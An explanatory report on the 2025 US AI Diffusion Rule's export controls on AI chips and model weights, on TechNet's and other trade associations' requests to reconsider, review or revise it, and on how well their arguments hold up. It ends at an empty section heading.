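# TechNet's opposition to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule

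## What the AI Diffusion Rule required, and who TechNet represents

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI chips and of the trained parameters of some AI models. The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. "Diffusion" meant the spread of AI capability around the world, which the rule aimed to steer rather than stop. The rule covered nearly every country, including close allies, but on very different terms. TechNet, a trade association of US technology executives, opposed it. The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, Commerce told its officials not to enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

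### From controls on China to a worldwide licence

An export control is a legal limit on sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most US controls require exporters to apply for a licence to ship items the government has listed to certain destinations, rather than banning those exports outright. Officials normally grant the licence if the stated policy is a "presumption of approval" and refuse it if the policy is a "presumption of denial". A licence exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying.

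These controls still apply after goods leave the United States, including to re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a country. "Foreign direct product" rules extend the controls to items that foreign factories make with US technology. This extension matters a great deal for AI chips because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading designs.

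The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. The restrictions initially targeted China, particularly its military and intelligence services. In October 2023, BIS extended them to other countries of concern and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated. BIS had judged that even small numbers of chips were dangerous in certain hands. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the formal text of the AI Diffusion Rule, added the judgement that very large numbers of chips could be a risk almost anywhere.

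BIS gave two main reasons for requiring licences worldwide. The first was to prevent diversion, since buyers can avoid a licence requirement that covers only some destinations by going through the others. BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary, but it did not estimate how many chips had been diverted. The second reason was that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, so controlling where the clusters are located gives some control over who can train such models. BIS wanted those clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse.

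BIS said the rule was meant to keep the most advanced models from countries of concern, give vetted users elsewhere access to the benefits, and preserve US technological leadership. It also wanted each generation of models to spread in stages, so that governments had time to learn the risks before it was widely available. The White House stated the commercial aim more bluntly in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called it essential not to "offshore" the technology and that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

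### Three tiers of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any destination, and then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different countries.

The rule gave the easiest terms to eighteen allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain, Italy, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies there could generally buy the chips under a licence exception, with no cap on quantity. The buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group and not to rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Eligibility depended on ownership as well as location, so a data centre in Paris with a parent company in Abu Dhabi could not use the exception.

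BIS kept its existing strict rules, with a presumption of denial, for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran.

All remaining countries formed the middle tier, and most of the rule's provisions concerned them. The tier included well over a hundred countries, among them India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Israel and Switzerland. It also split the European Union and NATO, because some members, such as Poland and Portugal, were not on the list of 18.

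### What a middle-tier country could buy

A buyer in the middle tier had three ways to get chips: a small order under a licence exception, an ordinary licence within the country cap, or status as a validated end user.

BIS measured all of these in total processing performance (TPP), a score for each chip that exporters add up across a shipment. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and by industry convention counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. In practice, the score is the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, the main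 threshold at which the worldwide licence requirement began.

The small-order exception covered up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per calendar year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly, not through a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's certificate within 30 days.

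Exporters needed a licence for larger purchases. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap, a combined total of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse licences after that. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap, and chips that broke down or left the country were subtracted from the total. A government that gave the US government suitable security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

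Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, makes these figures easier to picture. Nvidia's specification for the data-centre version gives about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, without the shortcut for sparse data that the rule's method excludes. The conversion is then:

- One H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP
- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips
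- Small-order limit: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 chips

A middle-tier country could have imported roughly 50,000 H100s under licence over three years, and a single company could have bought about 1,700 a year without a licence. BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward the country's cap, so small orders under the licence exception would not have counted. Because the cap limited total performance and not the number of chips, a country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached the cap with fewer of them.

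### Validated end users

The third way to get chips was for data-centre operators to become validated end users. BIS vets these companies in advance, and they can then receive chips without a separate licence for each order. The rule divided this status into a universal and a national form.

Universal status was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. One authorisation let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, but it could place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. A US cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent of up to 70,000 in India, for example, which is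 more than the rule's cap for India itself.

Middle-tier companies were also eligible for national status, but each authorisation covered one country and capped computing power at a level that rose over time. BIS set the caps to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need.

| Limit for middle-tier destinations | TPP | Approximate H100s |
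|---|---:|---:|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap after full increase | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

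The 50,000-chip cap limited only ordinary licensed sales. Chips held by national validated end users would not have counted toward it, and several of these users could have operated in the same country. From the second quarter of 2025, even one could have held more computing power than the country's entire cap.

To be validated, a company's data centres had to meet security standards in line with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest level for commercial cloud services. Core server areas could have no windows, and the sites needed either roving guards or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, account for its chips twice a year, and open its records to BIS. For a national validated end user, the guidelines also called for an arrangement between its government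 and Washington. How generous the system would have been in practice depended on how many companies could qualify and how fast BIS processed their applications. BIS set a target of 30 days from a complete application for universal status, but no target for national status.

### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced a licence requirement for model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. Because a thief can copy them anywhere instantly, BIS regarded even one case of diversion as potentially irreversible.

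The requirement applied to closed-weight models, those whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. To estimate that amount, BIS explained that in a simple network with N parameters, each training example takes 2N operations on the forward pass, when the model produces an output, and 4N on the backward pass, when training adjusts the weights. Training on D examples therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. By that estimate, a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments used to train language models.

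BIS chose a threshold of 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. At 40 percent of peak speed, a plausible rate for large training runs, a cluster of 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to perform that many operations, which supports BIS's description of small orders as well below what the most advanced models require. A cluster of 49,900 would need about two months. The country cap alone would therefore not have kept a determined country from training a model at the threshold if it had put all its licensed chips in one place, and BIS was counting on the most advanced models to require increasing amounts of computation.

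The rule set a presumption of denial for licences to send model weights to companies from outside the United States and the 18 allies. Companies from inside that group could receive weights under a licence exception and store them even in middle-tier countries if the facility met the security conditions. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had produced on chips subject to US controls.

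BIS did not control published model weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal it. The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a company in Brazil could still query the most advanced US models even though it could not have their weights.

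### The timetable

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comments on it. Export-control law exempts such rules from the usual notice period. The rule took effect on its release, 13 January 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet certain security conditions for data centres and stored model weights. Comments were also due by 15 May 2025, and the docket recorded 67 of them (BIS, 2025). BIS said the four-month gap was meant to give companies time to study the rule and respond. The gap also left the next administration to decide whether to go ahead with the rule.

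### TechNet and its members

TechNet lobbies for technology companies in Washington and in the states, working through their chief executives and other senior leaders. Linda Moore is its president and chief executive. TechNet's *Member Announcements* list Etsy, Strava, StubHub and the solar company Sunrun alongside AI developers. Few companies like those four export advanced chips or train models anywhere near the 10^26 threshold.

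Some members had far more at stake. The same announcements include OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop closed-weight models and so were directly exposed to the control on weights, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, joined at the same time as TSMC. The announcements are undated, so they do not establish that all four belonged when TechNet took its position in early 2025. Nvidia, Oracle and the largest cloud companies, which had the most obvious commercial interest in chip sales and overseas data centres, are not among the new members listed, though they may have joined earlier.

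## What TechNet asked for, and who joined it

TechNet criticised the AI Diffusion Rule severely, but its requests were moderate. It asked the Biden administration to reconsider the draft and the Trump administration to review the issued rule. TechNet did not demand the rule's withdrawal in any of the four documents relevant to its position, which date from December 2024 to March 2025. One of them does not mention the rule.

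Critics of a rule who sound alike can want different things, so it helps to separate four requests:

- Reconsidering a draft means thinking again before issuing it. Officials might then drop the draft, change it or publish it for comment.
- Reviewing a rule means examining one that officials have already issued. A review can end with no change.
- Revising a rule means changing some provisions and keeping the others.
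- Withdrawing a rule means repealing it, with or without a replacement.

### The joint letter of December 2024

In December 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was planning worldwide controls on AI chips. On 20 December TechNet and four other trade associations wrote to Jeffrey Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The co-signers were the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). The five associations sent a copy of the letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

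The government had not published the draft, so the associations relied on reports about it. In their letter, which SIIA published as *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), they objected mainly to the country caps, which they expected to drive buyers in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East towards Chinese suppliers. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the caps, arguing that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, and that BIS lacked the capacity to run a global licensing system.

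They also objected to the procedure. They understood that officials had classed the rule as "not economically significant", although the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold for economic significance. They argued that a rule above the threshold would have required public participation.

TechNet and the other associations asked the administration to "reconsider the path forward for these draft controls". SIIA described the request in similar terms when it announced that it had signed. The associations wanted the administration to follow a standard rulemaking process and consult industry before the rule took effect. They did not ask it to abandon the controls, and they did not specify what the outcome of the process should be.

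### The allies' separate appeals in early January

As publication approached, some of the co-signers made more specific requests on their own. ITI, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, asked Commerce to issue any such controls as a proposed rule, which would have no legal effect until the agency had taken comments and issued a final version. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, wrote to Raimondo with the request on 7 January 2025, Freifeld reported in *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* for Reuters.

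The Semiconductor Industry Association had made the same request the night before, with the alternative of leaving the matter to the incoming Trump administration. Data Center Dynamics reported both positions in *Tech trade bodies caution Biden against implementing AI chip gatekeeping rule*. The two options were nearly the same in practice, because Biden had less than two weeks left in office and a comment period of any normal length would have passed the decision to Trump.

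Oracle, which sells cloud computing and runs data centres abroad, used stronger language than either association. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, its executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2025), predicted that the framework would rank among the most destructive regulations ever to hit the US technology industry. Glueck accepted some controls but wanted them aimed at dangerous uses, such as weapons development and the training of the most advanced models, and at the very large data centres that such training needs. He argued that these data centres draw too much power to be hidden.

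Glueck was writing about a draft, and BIS changed at least one detail before issuing the rule. He wrote that the draft would take effect 60 days after publication, about half the time companies eventually got for most provisions. Oracle and others had complained about haste, but there is no evidence that their complaints caused the change.

### The day BIS issued the rule

Linda Moore, TechNet's president, responded on 13 January with a public statement rather than a letter. The draft TechNet had wanted the White House to reconsider was now law, and Moore asked nothing more of the outgoing administration. TechNet promised "detailed feedback" during the comment period and said it would work with the next administration on "any finalized policy".

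That phrase is the statement's only indication of what TechNet wanted to happen to the rule. An agency can later replace an interim final rule with a final one that takes account of the comments. Moore seems to have had this in mind, which would make the statement an early request for revision, although "any" allows for the possibility that there would be no final rule. Her criticism had hardly changed since December. She again objected to the country caps and ended with almost the same words as the joint letter, but she dropped the complaint about consultation, perhaps because BIS had now opened a comment period.

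Two of the December co-signers also issued statements that day. CCIA (2025) did repeat the complaint about procedure, and asked the incoming administration to "carefully review both the substance and process". TechNet did not ask for a review until March. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that the industry was "deeply disappointed". He offered to work with leaders in Washington but made no specific request.

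The chipmaker Nvidia was much harsher. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "regulatory morass", and looked forward to a return to policies like those of the first Trump administration. That implies withdrawing the rule, though Finkle did not explicitly ask for this.

A second joint letter went to President Biden on 13 January, and TechNet did not sign it. The six signatories were ITI, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), the National Association of Manufacturers, SEMI and the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council. In the letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they asked Biden to order officials to "immediately cease publication of last-minute regulations".

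This request came too late to affect the AI Diffusion Rule, though it sounds like the strongest demand that any of the associations made. The signatories noted that BIS had published the rule earlier that day, and they did not ask Biden to withdraw it. Their request could only stop future rules, and they singled out one on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. CCIA and SIIA did not sign either, so of the five associations that had written in December, only the two that had also made their own appeals in early January joined this one.

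### TechNet's two submissions in March

TechNet's next chance to raise the rule with the new administration was a public consultation on the AI Action Plan, a planned statement of federal AI policy. On 11 March, TechNet (2025) sent an 11-page comment to the National Science Foundation, which was collecting responses. The comment covered subjects including state AI laws, research funding, energy supply, privacy and government procurement, but it did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule or export controls on chips.

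TechNet suggested official programmes to export American AI, with security standards and incentives for buyers. It also warned that adversaries could steal model weights, and proposed that government and industry work together to strengthen security at AI laboratories and data centres. BIS had cited the same danger to justify its licence requirement for weights, but TechNet did not mention this.

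The terms of the consultation allowed TechNet to raise export controls in its response. CCIA (2025) did so, asking for "balanced export control and trade policies" that would protect national security without overly restricting access to foreign markets. TechNet was still interested in the subject, and nine days later it wrote to the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the rule alone.

In that letter, dated 20 March, TechNet (2025) encouraged the administration "to review the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule". It also said that the rule "could be improved" and made a page of recommendations, which together amount to a request for revision. In its press release, TechNet also described the request as a review but summarised its concerns more sharply, saying that overly broad controls would cede critical markets to foreign competitors.

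The letter is the only TechNet document that goes into which parts of the rule should survive. Under "positive aspects", TechNet listed:

- controls that depend on the country a chip goes to, rather than on what the buyer will use it for;
- the new licence exception for the 18 allies, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization;
- the new exception for companies that develop, make or store the chips, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing;
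- updates to two older exceptions, which cover some less powerful chips and some not designed for data centres;
- fewer regulatory hurdles for authorised and allied countries;
- more flexibility on small purchases.

TechNet preferred country-based controls, whereas Oracle's Glueck had wanted regulators to focus on particular uses and very large clusters.

TechNet proposed changes to the rule's central provisions. It wanted targeted controls based on specific risks instead of broad restrictions, and clear security standards instead of "arbitrary computing power thresholds". The country caps were such thresholds. TechNet also proposed giving countries access to more computing power if they signed stronger security agreements with Washington. BIS had already offered higher caps in return for assurances, so TechNet was asking for a more generous version of an existing provision.

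TechNet also asked Commerce to remove the distinction between open and closed models, but didn't say how. Commerce could have exempted closed-weight models from the licence requirement or extended the requirement to open ones. TechNet probably meant the first, since it argued for narrower controls throughout the letter.

In other respects TechNet wanted the government to do more, including tightening loopholes, improving verification and developing ways to monitor the flow of advanced chips around the world. The associations had cited BIS's lack of capacity as an objection to the rule in December, and TechNet now recommended giving BIS the resources to enforce targeted controls and help companies comply. It also wanted closer coordination with a wider group of allies and more support for domestic chip manufacturing. To limit China's AI development, it suggested that the administration consider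 the sanctions the first Trump administration had used against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

It is hard to say how much of the rule would have been left. Allies needed an exception only because the rule required a licence for every destination, so keeping the exception implies keeping some form of worldwide requirement. That is difficult to reconcile with a call for targeted controls, and TechNet did not address the conflict. Its recommendations would have replaced much of the rule's substance, but it presented them as improvements to a rule with parts worth keeping, so the letter counts as a request for revision rather than withdrawal.

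### The comments to BIS

TechNet had promised in January to give detailed feedback during the comment period. Searches for a TechNet filing in the rule's docket, BIS-2025-0001, found none. One may still exist, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's Federal Register entry gives the number of comments but not the commenters' names. TechNet may also have intended the letter to Lutnick as its feedback. The letter arrived eight weeks before the comment deadline, but it went to the Secretary and dealt with most provisions in a line or two.

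The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) did file, and in far more detail. On 15 April it told BIS that the rule was "flawed and warrants a significant rethink". It filed a month early to give the administration time to act before companies had to comply. It also argued that the rule conflicted with President Trump's executive order on removing barriers to American AI leadership.

Several of TechNet's objections concerned provisions it had listed as worth keeping. It said the manufacturing exception did not cover repair or refurbishment, so companies would need licences for routine work. It said the small-order limit would soon be out of date, because the processing performance of some members' products had almost quadrupled in two years. It also objected that the small-order exception excluded sales through distributors, even when the manufacturer knew who the final customer was.

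TechNet wanted BIS to base the tiers on the country groups already in the export regulations. It complained that the middle tier included more than twenty NATO allies, though comparing the alliance's membership with the rule's list of 18 top-tier countries gives nineteen. It pointed out that the caps gave India and Luxembourg the same allowance, and that a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap. It also expected exporters to apply early and for more chips than they needed, to secure a share before rivals did.

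Its most technical objection was that the same chips could be counted more than once. Chips cross several borders while factories make, package and test them, and a separate BIS rule presumed that many unfinished chips were advanced. In the association's example, chips with a real capacity of 900,000 TPP added 2.7 million TPP to the totals of the countries they passed through. This may overstate the problem, since BIS planned to count only licensed chips, and the manufacturing exception would have let at least some of these shipments go without a licence.

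TechNet set out principles for any approach to controlling AI chips, including that the rules be simple to follow and that officials check whether buyers could get comparable chips elsewhere. It did not ask BIS to repeal the rule. "Rethink" could mean either a thorough revision or a new rule.

### Who asked for withdrawal

All five associations that signed the December letter began by asking the White House to reconsider. Their later requests differed mainly in emphasis.

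| Association | Further requests before the rule came out | Requests on or after 13 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | None found | Review the rule and improve it |
| CCIA | None found | Review its substance and process |
| ITI | Issue a proposed rule instead | Stop publishing last-minute rules |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Issue a proposed rule, or leave the matter to Trump | Stop publishing last-minute rules; rethink this one |
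| SIIA | None found | None found |

The clear demand for withdrawal came from Congress. In April seven Republican senators, including Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker, urged Lutnick to "withdraw this rule and propose an alternative" before the compliance date of 15 May (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The senators made much the same argument as TechNet, that the caps would send buyers to China, but drew a different conclusion.

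Two Republican members of the House, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 30 April and encouraged "withdrawing the rule or making fundamental changes to its structure" (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). They evidently would have accepted either. TechNet had written to Lutnick about six weeks earlier and proposed only changes. By asking for a review, TechNet committed itself to less than the senators had with their demand, and left Lutnick free to repeal, amend or keep the rule.

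## TechNet's arguments and the replies to them

The joint letter of December 2024 and TechNet's own letter of March 2025 contain five arguments against the rule, some much stronger than others. TechNet relied most on the argument that the country caps would send buyers to China. That argument depends on how many chips China can make, which TechNet did not discuss.

### Would buyers have turned to China?

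The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The caps would leave middle-tier countries with less computing power than they need.
2. Those countries have the money and the motive to get it elsewhere.
3. Suppliers outside US control, above all Chinese ones, could provide it.
4. The caps would therefore cost American companies their customers and strengthen China, which defeats their purpose.

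TechNet named Brazil, India, Israel, Iceland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as countries able to invest outside US influence, and said China might eventually buy from the new producers. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) had made the case more fully two months earlier, naming four of the same six countries. Brookings expected cloud companies with universal status to reach their 7 percent limit in each of three large markets, which would use up most of the 25 percent they could place in the middle tier and leave little for most other countries.

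TechNet gave no estimate of demand in any of the six countries, and the first premise holds better in some places than in others. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, so the cap would have allowed about one H100 for every eight residents, though its data centres also serve customers abroad. The UAE might even have gained from the rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that buyers in parts of the Middle East already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and that the rule opened easier routes. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, gave the Emirati company G42 as an example of a firm that could seek national validated status. That status would have allowed G42 up to about 320,000 H100s in 2027, outside the country cap.

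Whether the cap would have left India short of chips is harder to judge. The cap was small for a country of 1.4 billion people, but three cloud companies with the equivalent of a million H100s each could together have placed another 210,000 there outside the cap. The answer would have depended on how many companies BIS approved and whether they chose to build in India.

Malaysia is the best example in support of TechNet's argument, although TechNet did not mention it. CSIS reported projections that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half suited to the newest Nvidia chips. If an H100 needs around 1.4 kilowatts, counting its server and cooling, all the chips allowed under the country cap would have used about 70 megawatts. Oracle alone planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put the company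 over the 7 percent limit. But in the same projections, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power this way, so part of any shortage in Malaysia would have been an intended effect of the rule.

The third premise is weak, at least for the three years the caps covered. Huawei's Ascend 910C was the leading Chinese alternative in early 2025. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put its speed at 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 12,480 TPP, about four-fifths of an H100's. Matching one country's cap would have taken about 63,000 910Cs. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in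 China. Even if Huawei had exported all 200,000, they would have matched the caps of about three countries.

Chinese companies were also short of chips. Anthropic cited reports that these companies had ordered 1.3 million Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, before the US government restricted it in April 2025.

There was some evidence that Chinese supply could grow. Goujon and colleagues cited a Financial Times report that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Ascend chips, had raised its yield from 20 to 40 percent in a year. Yield is the share of chips made without fatal defects, so this would have doubled output from the same factory. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that the yield of an earlier Ascend model had stayed at 20 percent. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* added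 that TSMC had reportedly made enough chip dies for Huawei to build a million 910Cs, despite US sanctions. But those dies came from Taiwan through a failure of enforcement, so they don't show how much Chinese factories can produce.

TechNet's argument is more plausible over a longer period. Chipmaking has very high fixed costs, and the think tank ITIF argued in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* that American sales abroad pay for the next generation of American chips while denying Chinese makers the scale they need. ITIF was writing about sales to China itself, but the same reasoning applies to the middle tier. CSIS thought some middle-tier countries might jointly build a modest alternative that depended on neither the United States nor China. Chinese companies could also compete without exporting chips. Goujon and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek, which published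 its R1 model in January 2025, charged about 4 percent of OpenAI's price for access to a comparable model.

The two sides disagreed partly about which years mattered most. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027, and if that is right, the few years in which China is weak would matter most. Someone who expects the competition to last decades has more reason to worry about losing customers.

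### Acting without allies

TechNet's second argument is that buyers can get around export controls wherever other governments do not apply them, and that the United States wrote this rule alone. It mentioned compliance gaps between the United States and its allies under earlier restrictions but gave no example.

Goujon and colleagues described how BIS made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories at once in October 2022, while foreign competitors had to withdraw only staff with US passports. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted spare parts and upgrades but still let their companies service machines already in China. Those companies argued that Chinese engineers would otherwise replace theirs. Meanwhile, SMIC kept improving its process with foreign help.

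The example applies less well to AI chips, because US companies design most of the advanced ones and US law covers them even when they are made abroad. A Dutch refusal to cooperate would not have created a rival to Nvidia. Allied governments matter mainly because they can catch smugglers.

Defenders of the rule also pointed to leaks in existing controls, but concluded that the controls had to be worldwide. The leaders of the House China Select Committee (2025), Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo on 2 January that China was using foreign subsidiaries and overseas cloud services to get access to American chips. They called for "a global answer to the PRC's global circumvention efforts". They granted that "reasonable minds can differ" on the draft's complexity but urged Raimondo to go ahead, and wanted some parts of the rule to be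 stricter. For example, they wanted to deny advanced chips to countries hosting a Chinese military base and to limit access to closed-weight models for countries hosting Huawei cloud infrastructure.

Anthropic cited smuggling cases, but some are better evidence than others. In one, 53,000 chips worth $12 million in total went to China through a South Korean company. They averaged about $230 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they cannot have been leading AI chips. South Korea was also one of the 18 allies with the easiest terms under the rule. A Singaporean case is more relevant. According to Anthropic, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Singapore was in the middle tier, and a sale that size would have needed a licence or a validated buyer.

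Overseas data centres posed a different problem because they let Chinese companies legally rent computing power that they could not import. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the AI Diffusion Rule and a companion rule on chip factories closed most of the existing routes, including this one, but smaller quantities could still get through under the small-order exception or within a country's cap.

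Anthropic also feared that American companies would move their own data centres abroad for cheap power and government money. It compared AI infrastructure with solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which US companies first commercialised and Chinese companies now dominate. It argued that without controls, the United States might depend on foreign data centres for its own AI within three to five years. However, CSIS cited figures showing that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was still in the United States.

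The dispute is about whether a worldwide licence requirement hinders cooperation or makes it possible. The security agreements TechNet wanted only work if a country cannot buy the same chips without signing, and the licence requirement gave Washington something to trade. TechNet's complaint about how few governments benefited from the rule was fair, but its own proposal depended on some of the leverage it was criticising.

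### Could anyone run the system?

TechNet's third argument was that exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of foreign competitors, and that BIS lacked the staff to supervise a worldwide system. If both claims were true, the caps would be costly to comply with and impossible to enforce.

The rule contradicts the first claim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) made BIS responsible for tracking the country caps by totalling the performance of the chips it had licensed to each country. BIS also set up a public dashboard for the results, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) shows. An exporter would have looked up how much of the cap remained and applied for a licence.

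The small-order exception comes closest to what TechNet described, because its annual limit covered a buyer's purchases from all sellers. But sellers did not have to collect competitors' sales figures. They needed only a certificate from the buyer that it had not reached the limit. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipments of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s, and the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit.

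The mistake was understandable in December 2024, when the associations had only press reports to rely on. But TechNet repeated it in March 2025, two months after BIS published the rule.

The claim about staffing is much stronger. CSIS noted that BIS would depend heavily on what buyers reported about themselves. A company that had used up its small-order allowance might get a second company to buy for it, and the exporter would be unlikely to notice. Records of the caps would also have been hard to keep current if companies applied before they had firm orders. CSIS asked how BIS would choose between applicants when too little of a cap remained for all of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the federal government was cutting its workforce at the time.

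Supporters of the rule did not dispute that BIS was short-staffed. Anthropic asked for more money for the agency, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote of "persistent enforcement failures" and recommended technology that can verify where a chip is. The disagreement is over whether the shortage counts against the rule. CSIS read the caps as an admission that BIS could not police every buyer, since fewer surplus chips in circulation would mean fewer that could reach China. If so, a short-staffed agency needs a cap more than a well-staffed one does, though it would still have struggled to process the licences that went with it.

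### Consultation and the $200 million threshold

The complaint about consultation in the joint letter that SIIA published was based on the premises that the rule was economically significant, regardless of how officials had labelled it, and that such rules require public participation.

The $200 million threshold comes from Executive Order 14094, which President Biden signed in April 2023. A rule whose yearly effect on the economy reaches the threshold needs a fuller analysis of costs and benefits. The associations compared the threshold with the value of the AI industry instead of the rule's yearly effect, but they may still have been right about the rule's label. CSIS put the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, so preventing the sale of 8,000 in a year would have reached $200 million. However, chips were scarce, and sellers might have found other customers for many of them.

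The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marked the rule as "significant" in its Federal Register entry. That category is wider than "economically significant" and includes rules that raise new legal or policy questions, so the entry does not show whether the rule was economically significant.

The second premise is legally wrong. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but it exempts rules involving a military or foreign affairs function. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately exempts most export controls. BIS could therefore have skipped prior comment whatever the rule's economic effect. The executive order encouraged agencies to involve the public, but it gave nobody a right to enforce that in court.

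The remaining complaint, about good practice, is reasonable. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments for four months, but the comment period ended on the day compliance began, so the bureau had no time to revise the rule in response to a comment sent at the deadline.

The change of president explains the lack of consultation better than a need for secrecy does. A defender of the rule could say that early notice lets the targets of a control stockpile, as had happened before. Goujon and colleagues described how the press reported on controls on high-bandwidth memory six months before they took effect, giving Huawei time to build up a supply. But BIS gave four months' warning of this rule even without consultation, and Anthropic said Chinese companies used that time to stockpile chips.

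### Open and closed models

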